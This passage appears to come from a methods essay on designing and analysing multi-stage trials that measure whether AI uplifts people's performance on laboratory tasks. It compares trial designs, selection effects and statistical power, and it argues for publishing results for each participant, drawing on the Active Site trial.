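| Everyone starts each stage afresh | 17% | 17% | 2.9% | 6.0% |
| Only those who pass continue | 43% | 26% | 7.3% | 9.1% |
| Recruits resemble those who pass without AI | 43% | 43% | 7.3% | 15.0% |
| Each person runs the whole sequence | – | – | 7.3% | 9.1% |

If everyone starts each stage afresh, the groups stay large and comparable, so this design correctly shows that AI has no effect at the second stage. But the 17% is an average stage probability, so the completion rates calculated from it are too low. The design is also expensive, because people who fail one stage still use staff time and materials at the next.

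Starting participants at a later stage can also change the result. Researchers have to supply what a successful first stage would have produced, which may be better than what participants would have made themselves. The supplied material may also replace help that AI would have given. This may have happened in the virology exercise run by Zhang and colleagues, where participants were given a key paper but the AI models had to find suitable literature themselves.

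When only people who pass a stage continue to the next, researchers measure each group's conditional probability of success at the later stage, including the effect of anything they learned in the earlier one. But the sample shrinks quickly. With 75 people in each group of the example, about 13 without AI and 26 with it would enter the second stage, and only five to seven in each group would enter a third. With 13 people, a 43% success rate is uncertain by about 27 percentage points either way.

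This design can measure the effect of AI at the second stage if researchers randomise again there, giving AI to a random half of the people who passed the first stage without it. In the example, both halves would succeed 43% of the time, which correctly shows no effect. Doing the same with people who passed the first stage with AI would give 26% in both halves. However, each comparison would involve even fewer people.

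A researcher can avoid the cost of running the first stage by recruiting people who resemble those who would reach the second. The sample can be as large as the budget allows, but the researcher has to know what such people are like. Matching on visible traits such as experience may not be enough, because recruits who start at the second stage have not shown the persistence needed to reach it. The right mix of recruits also depends on what AI was available in the first stage. In the example, 47% of the people who reach the second stage without AI are strong, compared with 23% of those who reach it with AI. A study that recruited the 47% mix would therefore overstate completion with AI by two thirds.

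A trial in which each person runs the whole sequence gives the correct completion rates and the total effect of AI, but it does not show which stage AI affected, and few people finish. Given the completion rate in the internet group, Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Active Site deliberately kept its tasks biologically unconnected for safety, so a trial that connected them would need a project that was harmless but still realistic.

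The Active Site trial combined several of these designs. Only some tasks had prerequisites, and participants chose how to divide their time among the tasks open to them. The final measurement task did not open until session 23 of 39. Hong and colleagues warn that, for individual tasks, they "cannot cleanly separate" the effect of AI from the effects of task difficulty, participant selection, prerequisites and timing.

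These influences could work in opposite directions. The median time to pass cell culture was 31 days with AI and 45 without, so a typical person with AI had two more weeks for virus production. The extra time would make AI's advice on virus production look more useful than it was, whereas weaker entrants would make it look less useful.

### Results for each participant

The most useful data would be each participant's results on every stage, published together. If everyone started each stage afresh, researchers could count how many people passed both stages instead of multiplying the averages. In the example, they would count 73 without AI and 91 with it, and could calculate the conditional rates of 43% and 26% from the same table. They could also measure AI's effect on the second stage by comparing everyone's results there. The counts would give the right completion rates as long as passing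 the first stage did not itself change a person's chance of passing the second.

Individual results from the Active Site trial would also show whether people who passed cell culture with AI did worse at cloning than those who passed it without AI. Worse results would suggest that AI had helped weaker people pass cell culture, although AI's effect on cloning could also explain the difference. The dates of attempts would let analysts compare people who had similar amounts of time left. A record of which tasks each person tried would distinguish those who failed from those who never started.

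Ability scores from before the trial would help show whether the entrants differed, but only if the test predicts success well. Based on the link between reasoning and cell culture in this trial, people who passed with AI probably scored only about one point lower on average than those who passed without it. Chance could easily produce a difference of two or three points in groups of this size, so reasoning scores alone could not reveal the selection.

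Publishing the pass-or-fail results would not reveal any laboratory methods. Five tasks have 32 possible combinations of passes and failures, so the results for both groups would fit in a table of 64 counts. If later trials used comparable tasks and reported results in the same form, analysts could combine the results into a larger sample.
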